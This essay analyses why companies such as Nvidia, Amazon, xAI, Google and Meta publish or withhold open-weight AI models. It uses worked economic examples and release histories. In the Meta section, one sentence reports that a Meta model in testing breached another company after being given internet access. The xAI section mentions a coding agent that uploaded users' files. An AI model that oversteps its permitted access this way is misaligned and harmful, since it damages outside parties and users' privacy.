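The deal had not closed by late November 2026, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Huang resigned in mid-November over reports about his private life. Mint reported worries that a new leader might drop the open-model strategy, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, promised to keep fighting for open AI regardless. The board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate Huang. According to people who spoke to Reuters, President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened, partly because they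 saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models.

Many informed people thought Huang's departure from Nvidia mattered, though it hardly should have if the company's interest in cheap models followed simply from its selling chips. They may have been wrong, or they may have seen that the size of the budget and the choice of projects depend a good deal on who is in charge, even if the company's general interest in cheap models doesn't. Huang was gone for less than two weeks, which was too short a time to show which was true.

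### Cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, and a free model gives people a reason to rent them. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* argues that cloud companies now make software cheap to sell hardware by the hour, the reverse of Microsoft's old strategy of making hardware cheap to sell software. Besides Bedrock, Amazon runs SageMaker JumpStart, which Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* lists among the places where customers can get Nvidia's model.

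The same companies also earn money from closed models. Amazon, for example, presumably keeps part of what its customers pay for Claude. This income weakens the motive but doesn't necessarily remove it. If a cloud company replaces the chip seller in the worked example and receives half of the closed model's fee, it charges 20 for computing, the laboratory charges 40, and users buy 40 units. The cloud company earns 800 from computing and 800 from its share of the fee, for a total of 1,600, compared with the 2,500 it would earn with a free model.

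But cloud companies are much further from being monopolists than Nvidia is. Any of them can host a model whose weights are public, so competition on price shrinks their margins. Only the hosts a developer chooses can offer its closed model, so they face fewer competitors. A share of Claude's fees could easily be worth more to Amazon than a thin margin on a model that Microsoft sells too. Once computing power stops being scarce, a cloud company will gain much from free models only if it can run them more cheaply than its competitors, perhaps on chips of its own design.

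This may explain why Amazon designs chips, but not why it published its own model, Ergo. A monopolist that owns both the model and the computing would charge 50 for the pair and earn 2,500, the same as it earns when someone else's model is free. So a cloud company gains from having a good model it can use without paying a fee, and it doesn't need to publish any weights to have one.

Nvidia sells chips to every host and to companies with their own data centres, so it benefits from a model only if the model spreads widely. Amazon rents out computing only in its own data centres, and when it publishes Ergo, other clouds can host the model on Nvidia processors. Google, which also designs its own chips, publishes only its smaller models.

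A cloud company's reasons for publishing a model are therefore closer to those of any other developer that is behind. For instance, customers may trust a model more if they can take it elsewhere. Amazon gives up little by publishing Ergo, because few people would pay extra for a closed version while Claude is available on the same service. If a later Ergo were the best model in the world, Amazon would have the same reason to keep it closed that Moonshot would have if Kimi were the best.

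Something similar happened with the game Dungeons & Dragons. In 2000 its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, let other companies use the core rules for free, expecting that a common system would sell its rulebooks. Gwern credits the policy with much of the game's later success. In November 2022, when the game had become far more valuable, the company tried to impose a stricter licence. Other publishers threatened to fight in court and to abandon the game's original material, and the company backed down. The complement argument had been right for two decades, but the company was tempted to abandon the strategy because it had succeeded.

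### Who pays for the training?

Every company that sells computing benefits from a free model, whoever paid to train it, so each would prefer that somebody else paid. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. A commenter in Hacker News' *Laws of Tech* (2019), a discussion of Gwern's essay, suspected that the strategy needs a "greater fool" to supply the layer that earns nothing.

Suppose four companies would share the gain of 1,389 equally, and a free model costs 600 to train. (This ignores how competition between the four would affect the price of computing.) Together, they would gain more than twice the cost. But each would gain only 347, so none will pay for the model alone.

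The problem is also worse for models than for most of Spolsky's examples. IBM published a technical manual, and Sun and HP paid a small company's programmers. Gwern presents the strategy as attractive partly because it often takes only a modest investment. A competitive model costs far more than a manual, and its owner soon has to pay to replace it.

One of several replies is that the gain is not evenly spread. A single company that received 60% of it, or 833, would pay the 600 by itself and let the others benefit. Nvidia is the obvious candidate. Its position also explains why it would spend money on Poolside, since a company that captures much of the benefit can pay others to train models as well as train its own.

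Companies can also share the cost. Raymond's example, which Gwern quotes, is the Apache web server. Several companies that competed with Microsoft contributed to it, and each got a better product than it could have afforded alone. Lambert's proposed consortium for open models would work similarly. However, a company could contribute to Apache by assigning a few engineers and see its own improvements in the next version, while a large training run needs a lot of money at once, and somebody has to decide what to train. Cooperation on policy is much easier because signing a letter takes almost no money or effort. Mint counts 25 companies behind the July 2026 letter that asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly, and very few of them train strong models.

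The best reply is that free riding limits itself, because a chip seller should spend little on models while others publish strong ones and much more if they stop. Suppose a Chinese laboratory already publishes a model with a shortfall of 10. If Nvidia paid for one with a shortfall of 5, its income would rise by only 231, from 2,025 to 2,256. If no other free model existed, the same model would be worth 1,145 to Nvidia. On this account, Nvidia's modest position near the open frontier is weak evidence of what it would do if Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek disappeared.

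That reply assumes that a company can catch up when it needs to. Nvidia would have to build a model several times larger than Lightning and good enough to replace the best Chinese ones, while the closed laboratories kept improving. More money would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Continuing to build smaller models keeps a team together and makes it faster to expand later, so part of the $26 billion could be seen as insurance. Nvidia also has reason to act before Chinese developers stop, because two Republican committee chairs in the House want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Customers under such a ban couldn't use Kimi, even though it is free.

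### Selling chips to the closed laboratories

Lambert has doubts about Nvidia because the closed laboratories are among its largest customers, whether they buy its chips directly or rent them through cloud companies. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In the worked example, 1,111 of the chip seller's 1,389 comes from the closed model's owner.

The worked example leaves out that laboratories spend their income on more chips, which they need for training. Suppose the closed laboratory spent all of its 1,111 this way, and chips still cost nothing to make. The chip seller would then earn 2,222, which is still less than the 2,500 it earns with a free model. But laboratories also spend their investors' money. Once a laboratory's spending on training chips exceeds about 1.25 times its income from model fees, the chip seller is better off if models stay closed. (This takes the extreme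 case in which a free model ends that spending entirely and its own developer buys no chips.)

Investors provide this money because they expect closed models to be very profitable later. A free model that is nearly as good threatens that expectation, and with it much of the demand for chips. Nvidia is also exposed because the lenders who finance its customers' data centres want to be sure that somebody will pay for the computing. Avcioglu reports that in August 2026, the day before it released Lightning, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for these data centres.

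Defenders of the view can answer that Nvidia is in a weak position if it has few customers. The largest laboratories can bargain over prices, and some have alternatives to its chips. Google designs processors with Broadcom, and AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several laboratories, according to NDTV. Gwern compares the ideal position for a seller to that of an arms dealer who sells to every side. Thousands of companies running open models can't design their own chips or negotiate as a group, so Nvidia may accept some harm to the laboratories to gain customers who are less able to leave.

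Nvidia can also choose which models to publish. Lightning handles routine work, while a larger model, which may be closed, does the planning. A laboratory selling the closed model loses some income but keeps its main business, and the lower price may lead customers to use agents for more tasks, including some that need the closed model. A free model that beat Claude would threaten the laboratories' finances much more.

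Nvidia therefore seems to benefit most from free models that are good enough to create many new chip buyers and hold down closed laboratories' prices, but not so good that investors abandon those laboratories. Nobody knows how good that is. The level may change as the laboratories come to depend less on outside money, because a laboratory that buys chips with its own profits is more likely to keep buying them when free models push its prices down.

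## The view that open models will persist a step behind the best

Companies that sell models may keep selling their flagships while giving away models that are smaller, older or missing some capabilities. Open models would then keep improving but always trail the best. Lambert's forecast of more small open models and fewer near the frontier is one version of this view. Some companies already describe their policy this way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Meta would usually keep its strongest models closed but continue to publish good ones, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). Alibaba similarly plans to publish only smaller versions of Qwen4-Max.

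The hope is that a weaker free model brings most of the benefits of publishing without tempting many customers away from the flagship.

### Selling two versions of one product

In what economists call versioning, a seller offers several versions of a product at different prices, so that customers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. *Versioning* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) gives the example of a seller of information with 100 customers, some of whom care a lot about getting the information immediately.

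| What each customer would pay | 40 impatient customers | 60 patient customers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate version | $100 | $50 |
| Delayed version | $40 | $30 |

If the seller offers only the immediate version, the best price is $50, which brings in $5,000. The seller would like to charge the impatient customers $100 and sell the patient ones a delayed version for $30. But an impatient customer would then buy the delayed version, which is worth $40 to them, and gain $10. So the seller has to cut the immediate price to $90. It then earns $3,600 from the impatient customers and $1,800 from the patient ones, or $5,400 in total.

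Film studios do something similar when they show a film in cinemas first and offer it for home viewing later. Eager viewers pay for a ticket, and the studio still earns money from people who wait.

Shapiro and Varian also prove that a seller in this position makes the cheap version worse than it needs to be, even if a better one would cost nothing extra to supply. The poor quality keeps high-paying customers from switching to it. A developer that has already trained its flagship model could release the weights at almost no cost, but it may withhold them for the same reason.

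Unlike the delayed version in the example, open weights are free. If the seller gave the delayed version away, impatient customers would pay at most $60 for the immediate one, and the seller could earn at most $2,400. That is $3,000 less than it earns by charging for both. Versioning alone therefore doesn't justify releasing a free model. The release also has to bring in enough adoption, feedback or other benefits to make up for the lost income.

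The seller can reduce the loss by making the free version worse. If both groups valued the free version at only $10, the seller could charge everyone $40 for the immediate version and earn $4,000. But a worse free version will attract fewer users. How far behind a developer keeps its open model depends on this trade-off.

The loss is also smaller if the free model reaches people who would never have bought the flagship. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* derives a related rule for a monopolist that charges for both versions. Adding a lower-quality version is profitable if it would reach a larger share of the market than the better version, with each sold alone at its most profitable price. A small model that runs on phones could plausibly reach more people than a flagship, but an old flagship that needs a data centre probably couldn't.

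### When an old model becomes worth publishing

Suppose a model earns 100 a month at launch, and publishing it would end that income but bring benefits worth 40 a month. Better models keep drawing customers away, so the income falls by a fraction $r$ each month. The developer should wait until the income has fallen to 40:

$$100(1-r)^t = 40, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln (1-r)}.$$

Publishing a model pays after about 5.6 months if income from keeping it closed falls by 15% a month, and after about 3.2 months if that income falls by 25% a month. Faster competition therefore shortens the delay before release, because a closed model loses its value sooner.

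The calculation leaves out several things, and some of them change the answer a lot:

| Assumption | Delay if income falls 15% a month | Delay if income falls 25% a month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Publishing ends only half of the income | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| The free model also costs the developer's newer flagship 20 a month | 9.9 months | 5.6 months |
| The benefits of publishing fall by 10% a month | 16 months | 5 months |

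The last row matters most. People download an open model because it is better than the other open models, and that advantage fades as the model ages. If the benefits of publishing fall as fast as the income, they never exceed it, and the developer never publishes. Faster competition shortens the delay only if it reduces the income more than the benefits.

Competition among open models also limits how long a developer can usefully wait before publishing. Open models are only about four months behind, so a leading laboratory that waited 5.6 months would probably be publishing a model worse than the best open one, and the benefits would be well below 40. It would have to publish sooner or have another reason to publish.

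The example also leaves out customers who expect a free release and decide to wait for it, the staff time needed to prepare the weights, and the risk of misuse and lawsuits. A developer can't take back weights it has released, so if it is unsure what its model will be worth, it has a reason to wait longer than the formula implies.

### Size, age and missing capabilities

Developers can hold back in three ways, which affect the open frontier differently. These correspond to the performance-based, time-based and feature-based versions that Dedeke describes in *Self-Selection Strategies for Information Goods*.

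When a developer publishes only small models, the open frontier rises only if one of them beats every larger open model, which seldom happens. The release still improves what people can run on their own machines, and the small models get better with each generation, but the flagship's full capability never becomes openly available.

A developer that waits does eventually release the full capabilities of its old flagship, which raises the open frontier if no competitor has released a better open model in the meantime.

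A model with some capabilities removed could match the flagship on most tasks on the day it comes out and still be useless for others, such as finding security flaws. The lag would then vary by task, and open models could be a month behind in writing but years behind in hacking. Developers have begun to move in this direction. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba introduced stronger security measures with Qwen4-Max, after similar moves by Tencent and Moonshot.

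### xAI's old models

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the clearest case of release by age. It published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, roughly four months after launching it, according to Futurism. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) says the model has 314 billion parameters and is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use. xAI published only the raw model from the end of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. This version had not been tuned for conversation, so xAI withheld some capability as well as delaying the release.

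The next models stayed closed for longer. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, which it expected within a few months, as Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees* reported. The weights appeared in August, about a year after Grok 2's launch. (Musk called the model Grok 2.5. If the weights are from a version of late 2024, the delay was nearer eight months.)

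The terms had also become stricter. xAI (2025) replaced Apache 2.0 with its own revocable licence, which forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Under another clause, however, the licence doesn't restrict the use of outputs, so it isn't clear how a court would interpret the ban. A user who sues anyone over intellectual property in the model loses the licence and has to delete every copy.

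At the same time, Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Alomar (2025) covered the same promise in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*. The headline is confusing because paying users had already been using Grok 3 since February.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | about 4 months |
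| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | about a year |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | promised for about February 2026 | apparently at least 17 months |

Musk appears to have missed the deadline by a wide margin. On 9 February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In April the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry still described the older model. That spring, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that xAI had not opened its most current models, Piedmont Exedra reported. Asked about xAI's advanced versions of Grok, he said, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

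That testimony was about xAI's newest models, so it doesn't settle whether xAI had open-sourced Grok 3. The most direct evidence is weaker because it comes from a summary of a Reddit discussion. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* described the model as still unreleased in July 2026, and there is no sign that xAI has published it since. That July, xAI did publish the source code of Grok Build, a coding agent that had been uploading users' files to xAI's servers. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* presents this release as an attempt to rebuild trust.

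On the assumptions of the worked example, xAI should have published Grok 3 long ago, because an income that started at 100 and fell by 15% a month would be about 6 after 17 months. Perhaps the benefits of publishing it had fallen too. Grok 2 offered little by the time xAI published it, since anyone could already download stronger models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, has shown 7,813 downloads in a month and no hosting provider running the model. The restrictive licence and the eight processors it needs may also have put people off. But if so few people want an old model, even a little preparation is enough to make a company postpone its release.

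xAI, Musk's company, may also be late with all its releases. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* noted in June 2026 that xAI had delayed Grok 5 several times, and that tests ranked Grok 4 below models from more than ten competitors. This counts against the view that companies publish their weights when they are behind, because xAI was well behind and still didn't publish. It may still have had income to protect, since it sold Grok to subscribers of Musk's social network X, who probably don't compare many models before paying.

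### Google's small models

Google has limited the size of its open models, and much more consistently. Its open Gemma models come from the same research as its closed Gemini models. The largest version had 27 billion parameters in both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and 31 billion in Gemma 4, which Google published in April 2026. According to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 90 times as many as the largest Gemma 4 model.

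Gemma 4 appeared in four sizes, the smallest of which run on phones, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a fifth. Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* links the release to the research behind Gemini 3 Pro, which Google launched at the end of 2025. Outsiders therefore got a small model based on that research a few months after paying customers got the large one.

Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reports more than 400 million downloads since the first generation and more than 100,000 variants made by outsiders, and says the open models "complement our Gemini models". In the economic sense, this would mean that using Gemma leads people to buy more Gemini. Some users probably do, such as developers who try out an idea on a laptop and later need a stronger model. Others use Gemma to summarize documents and no longer need to pay Google for that. Google can afford to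 lose these customers if most people who run a model on a phone or a private computer would never have bought Gemini for the same job.

Google's terms have also become more permissive, while xAI's have become stricter. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, which Techzine calls a clear break from the more restrictive terms of earlier versions. Techzine also notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B scores close to the largest Gemma on several measures. Google may have loosened its licence because developers could easily choose a Qwen model of the same size.

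Release by size looks like the most stable of the three forms, since it has lasted several generations and threatens little of Google's income. But it does almost nothing to advance the strongest open models. If every developer adopted Google's policy, open models would be limited to what about 30 billion parameters can do, and they would trail the best models by much more than four months.

### Whether users will accept less than the best

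Mozilla describes the gap between open and closed models as resetting with every release cycle, which is roughly what this view predicts. Closed laboratories pull ahead, then open developers catch up to the closed laboratories' earlier level.

Mozilla's own figures fit a constant gap less well. Mozilla measures models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. The best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, but that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Trends like these rest on few models and often do not last, so they are weak evidence that the gap will close, but they are a reason to doubt that it is fixed.

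The main argument against a stable second tier is that errors compound when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 78% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes only 36%. A small difference in quality can therefore be worth a lot of money. If users of agents all want the best model, few will adopt a weaker free one, and its developer will gain little from releasing it.

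A deal between OpenAI and SpaceX is similar evidence. SpaceX trains its own Grok models and bought the coding tool Cursor, which it renamed Grok Build. In December 2026 it still wanted OpenAI's GPT-6 models in that tool, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Stratechery's observation that demand concentrates on Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with this.

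The argument is good for hard tasks, but it probably overstates how many tasks are hard. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which narrows the difference in the example. Mozilla finds that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours. With programs like Nvidia's Switchyard, an agent needs the flagship only for the hard steps. Chinese models' large share of OpenRouter traffic suggests that many paying developers already choose models that are less than the best.

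The bigger threat to this arrangement is a rival that releases models closer to its best. A company that publishes a small or old model gets little attention if a competitor publishes a large new one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The other developers then have to release something stronger or accept that their open models will matter mainly to people who need a small one.

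## Whether a company that earns from advertising keeps releasing models: Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all of its money from advertising. Until 2026 it didn't sell access to its models, so a hosting provider that offered Llama took no customers from it. $V$ was therefore close to zero, so even a small benefit $A$ made publishing worthwhile. Meta reversed its release policy twice in 2026, even though this reasoning would make it the most dependable publisher among the leading developers.

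| Launch | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | at launch, for approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | at launch |
| April and July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | at launch |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | at launch, except Behemoth |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 October, apparently as Muse Spark Open |
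| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | at launch |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | closed |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | closed |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | closed |

Nvidia sells more chips when good free models exist, but Meta doesn't obviously sell more advertising. Meta had little to gain or lose by publishing its models, so its reasons for and against doing so were both fairly weak, and modest changes could alter its decision.

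### The Llama models

Joëlle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, recalled in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* that the first Llama came out of the company's research laboratory. Researchers had to apply for the weights, but somebody soon posted them online. A Meta product team built Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the company allowed commercial use of both. Scientific American credits Llama with helping to popularize open-weight language models.

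Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for publishing models in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He called open-source AI "the world's best shot" at spreading the technology's benefits (quoted in Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*). Because selling access to models was not Meta's business, he wrote, publishing Llama didn't reduce its revenue or its ability to pay for research, as it would for a closed developer. He also didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed models the way it depended on Apple's rules for phone apps.

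Wanting independence is a weak reason for Meta to publish its models, because the company could also become independent by training a good model and keeping it private, or by downloading someone else's open one. The argument about revenue is better, but it only shows that publishing costs Meta little, and it no longer applies once Meta starts selling access to its models.

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and previewed Behemoth, a larger one meant to help train the others. Zuckerberg had said the month before that people had downloaded Llama a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. But users' reactions to Llama and its independent rankings were middling, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr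 Wang.

Meta showed the first signs of a retreat from open releases that summer. In mid-July The New York Times reported that leaders of the new unit had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model instead. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", which MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) covered the next day. He still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but he expected new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The letter left Meta room to publish fewer weights, since a company can also share benefits widely through a free app.

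### The closed Muse Spark

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. When it launched in April 2026, people could use it on Meta's website and app, and selected customers got a private preview of an API. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models. The programmer Addy Osmani noted that Meta also wrote on its blog that it hoped to open future versions, if appropriate. So Meta never announced that it was giving up on open releases, although many people concluded that it was.

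Meta began selling access more widely with Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). It priced the model low, and Zuckerberg called other laboratories' pricing "very extreme". *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising revenue, while many rivals depend on API margins and subscriptions.

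Charging a low price for a model has some of the same effects as publishing its weights. It pushes down what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge and makes AI cheaper for everyone who builds on it. Unlike publishing the weights, it also lets Meta keep control of the model and raise the price later. The complement argument predicts that an advertising company will want models to be cheap, but not necessarily that it will want them to be open.

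### Muse Glimmer and "The Future is for Everyone"

On 23 July Zuckerberg launched an advertising campaign for an optimistic view of AI, with a video claiming that competitors promote fear (Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). On 10 August he published an essay of more than 6,000 words on the same theme, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Its main argument is about the balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that society is safest when as many people as possible have access to superintelligence. The most dangerous course, he argues, would be for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

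This supports wide access more clearly than it supports open weights. People who pay for Claude or use Meta's free assistant can use a strong model without holding its weights. Open weights have an added benefit when the seller might cut people off, raise prices or change how the model behaves. Zuckerberg separately argues that open source prevents centralization and that restricting it would be a mistake. But he made only a modest commitment, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new laboratories were running.

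Zuckerberg also promised to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. The directors could block a release that Zuckerberg wanted, though the essay mentions no power to order one. According to the essay, Meta is founder-controlled, so he also has a good deal of influence over the board.

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Financial Express, the 30-billion-parameter model is designed for agents, runs on a laptop and was distilled from Muse Spark 1.2. Amanda Brock, who runs the British advocacy group OpenUK, called Meta's new open-weight models "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective" (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

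Meta also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 itself "in the coming weeks". Financial Express described 1.2 as the company's most advanced model at the time.

### Muse Spark Open and the ten-week delay

By the time Meta kept that promise, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its flagship. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, and on 12 October Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it presented as rivals to the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Muse Spark Open followed three days later, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company wants everyone to have access to the best models.

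Wang's policy is more restrained. He would usually keep the strongest models closed, for reasons of both safety and capability. Yicai reports his remark in Chinese, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports the same substance in English, crediting Bloomberg. "Capability" could mean that stronger models are riskier, but Wang had already mentioned safety, so it more likely means that Meta wants to keep its technical lead.

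Meta didn't say in its announcement which version of Muse Spark it had published. Some observers thought the model was a copy of 1.3 that safety training had damaged. Lambert inferred that it was a safety-tuned Muse Spark 1.2, because Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2, and because the open model would then be only one point weaker than the original on Artificial Analysis's index. Meta's PyTorch team, which works on a widely used programming library for AI, had already made this close to certain two days earlier, when it titled its release-day post *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

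*Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) dates the closed version to 5 August, so the release delay was 71 days. Llama had no delay, and Meta has not yet released the weights of the original Muse Spark.

Part of the ten weeks probably went into additional *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model how to behave. According to PyTorch, Meta wanted the model to resist misuse even without its usual filters. A delay of about this length would also make commercial sense. In his August essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model they can get. He was writing about competition between countries, but the same holds for companies.

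The PyTorch team also says that Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta was still selling, share a *base model*, the network before post-training. If 1.3 is better, the improvement must come from post-training, and outsiders now have a good starting point for matching it. In this respect Meta held back less than one might assume from the version numbers. The same may not be true of Wonder, since Meta hasn't said whether it has the same base model.

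### What the licence protects

Meta did not offer the larger model on Glimmer's permissive terms. Lambert lists four main restrictions in the licence Meta wrote for it, each protecting something different.

The "Built with Muse" labeling rule protects the reputation Meta gains from publishing, since a developer gets no credit when its model runs unnamed inside another company's product. Meta had a similar rule for Llama, but Lambert says almost nobody complies with such rules.

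*The revenue threshold.* This protects Meta's income from selling access. On Lambert's reading, the limit of $20 million a month counts everything a company takes in, whatever its business. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives a different account, in which the threshold is $20 million over the previous twelve months and applies to companies that offer the model through an API or a similar service. The difference matters to many users:

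| Company | Lambert's account | Financial Express' account |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider with $50 million a year in revenue | free | needs an agreement |
| Retailer with $1 billion a year that uses the model in its shopping app | needs an agreement | probably free |
| Large cloud company that sells access to the model | needs an agreement | needs an agreement |

Meta's announcement doesn't settle the question. It mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. On either account, though, the largest cloud companies have to negotiate with Meta before they can resell the model. Lambert says other developers use such clauses to get a share of hosts' revenue.

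Meta's acceptable-use policy requires users to agree not to do certain things with the model. This gives Meta grounds to act against someone who misuses the model, and some protection from blame. It can't stop a person who already has the weights and doesn't care about the licence. It also means the model isn't open source in the strict sense.

The same conditions cover modified versions of the model and the text it produces. Without this clause, a host could train a second model on the first one's outputs and sell it free of Meta's terms. Financial Express says developers may distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open, but Lambert considers this legally unclear. The clause is in tension with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe."

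Under Meta's older licence, companies needed a special licence for Llama 3 only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*. Very few companies are that large, and most of those compete with Meta for people's attention. A small hosting company could sell access to Llama 3 without asking Meta. The Muse licence instead targets resale, as one would expect from a company that now has API income to protect.

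The restrictions may not achieve much. No court has tested the licence, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He considers the licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. European law gives Meta little reason to loosen the terms. TechCentral.ie notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements, but only if they pose no systemic risk, and regulators would probably decide that a model this capable does pose one.

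### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

Meta has given two explanations. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter and Wang's statement mention safety, while the August essay implies that the new laboratories first needed time to get started. All other explanations are outsiders' inferences.

The safety explanation is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision in October to publish a later and presumably more capable version of the model it had kept closed in April. Improved safety training may explain the change, but Meta doesn't seem to have been unusually cautious otherwise. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Wang said in September that the company, unlike other leading laboratories, had not needed to pause any work over safety. By then, a Meta model in testing had breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access. Safety probably affects how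 Meta prepares a release more than whether it makes one.

Meta's competitive position fits the dates better. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, which was a disappointment, but withheld those of Muse Spark, which scored higher than the best open model. Non_Interactive's essay describes this sequence. But if Meta closed the model because the company was catching up, it did so before overtaking the leaders. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark led in some medical and visual tests but fell short in coding and agentic work.

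Cost explains less than it seems to about why Meta would withhold a model, because the money is spent whether or not the model is released. Zuckerberg planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, mostly on AI. Spending on that scale matters if it leads investors to ask for income from the models, or if it has produced methods worth hiding. There is some evidence that it has produced such methods. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its whole training process over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Competitors could learn about the new architecture from the weights, but they couldn't use them to work out Meta's data selection or most of its training methods.

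Meta had hardly any income from an API in April, so that income cannot have been a large part of the reason. Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) described Meta's AI at that time as earning money through better products and advertising. Meta may have been planning ahead, since it is much easier to start charging for a model that nobody can download.

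By October Meta was earning income from its models. Wonder cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Spark cost $1.25 and $4.25, according to Amplifying (2026). A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would bring in $8 on Wonder but $2.10 on Spark. Publishing an old version of Spark therefore mostly threatens income from the cheaper product, and Meta keeps its highest-priced one. This is the versioning strategy from the previous section, with the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as the free version.

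Selling access also brings in data. According to its API documentation, Meta offers large discounts to customers who let it train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. It gets no such data from people who run Muse Spark Open on their own computers. Publishing a model would therefore deprive Meta of data even if its API earned no profit, and an advertising company that can afford to sell at a loss may care more about the data than about the revenue.

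### Why Meta started publishing again

Chinese competition offers the simplest explanation for the return. In April Muse Spark would have been the strongest open model in the world. By October Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both stronger than Muse Spark Open. Customers who wanted a free model of that quality already had one, so withholding 1.2 no longer protected much income. Meta thus kept the model that would have led the open field and published one that didn't. (This is one company and two decisions, which is thin evidence for a rule.)

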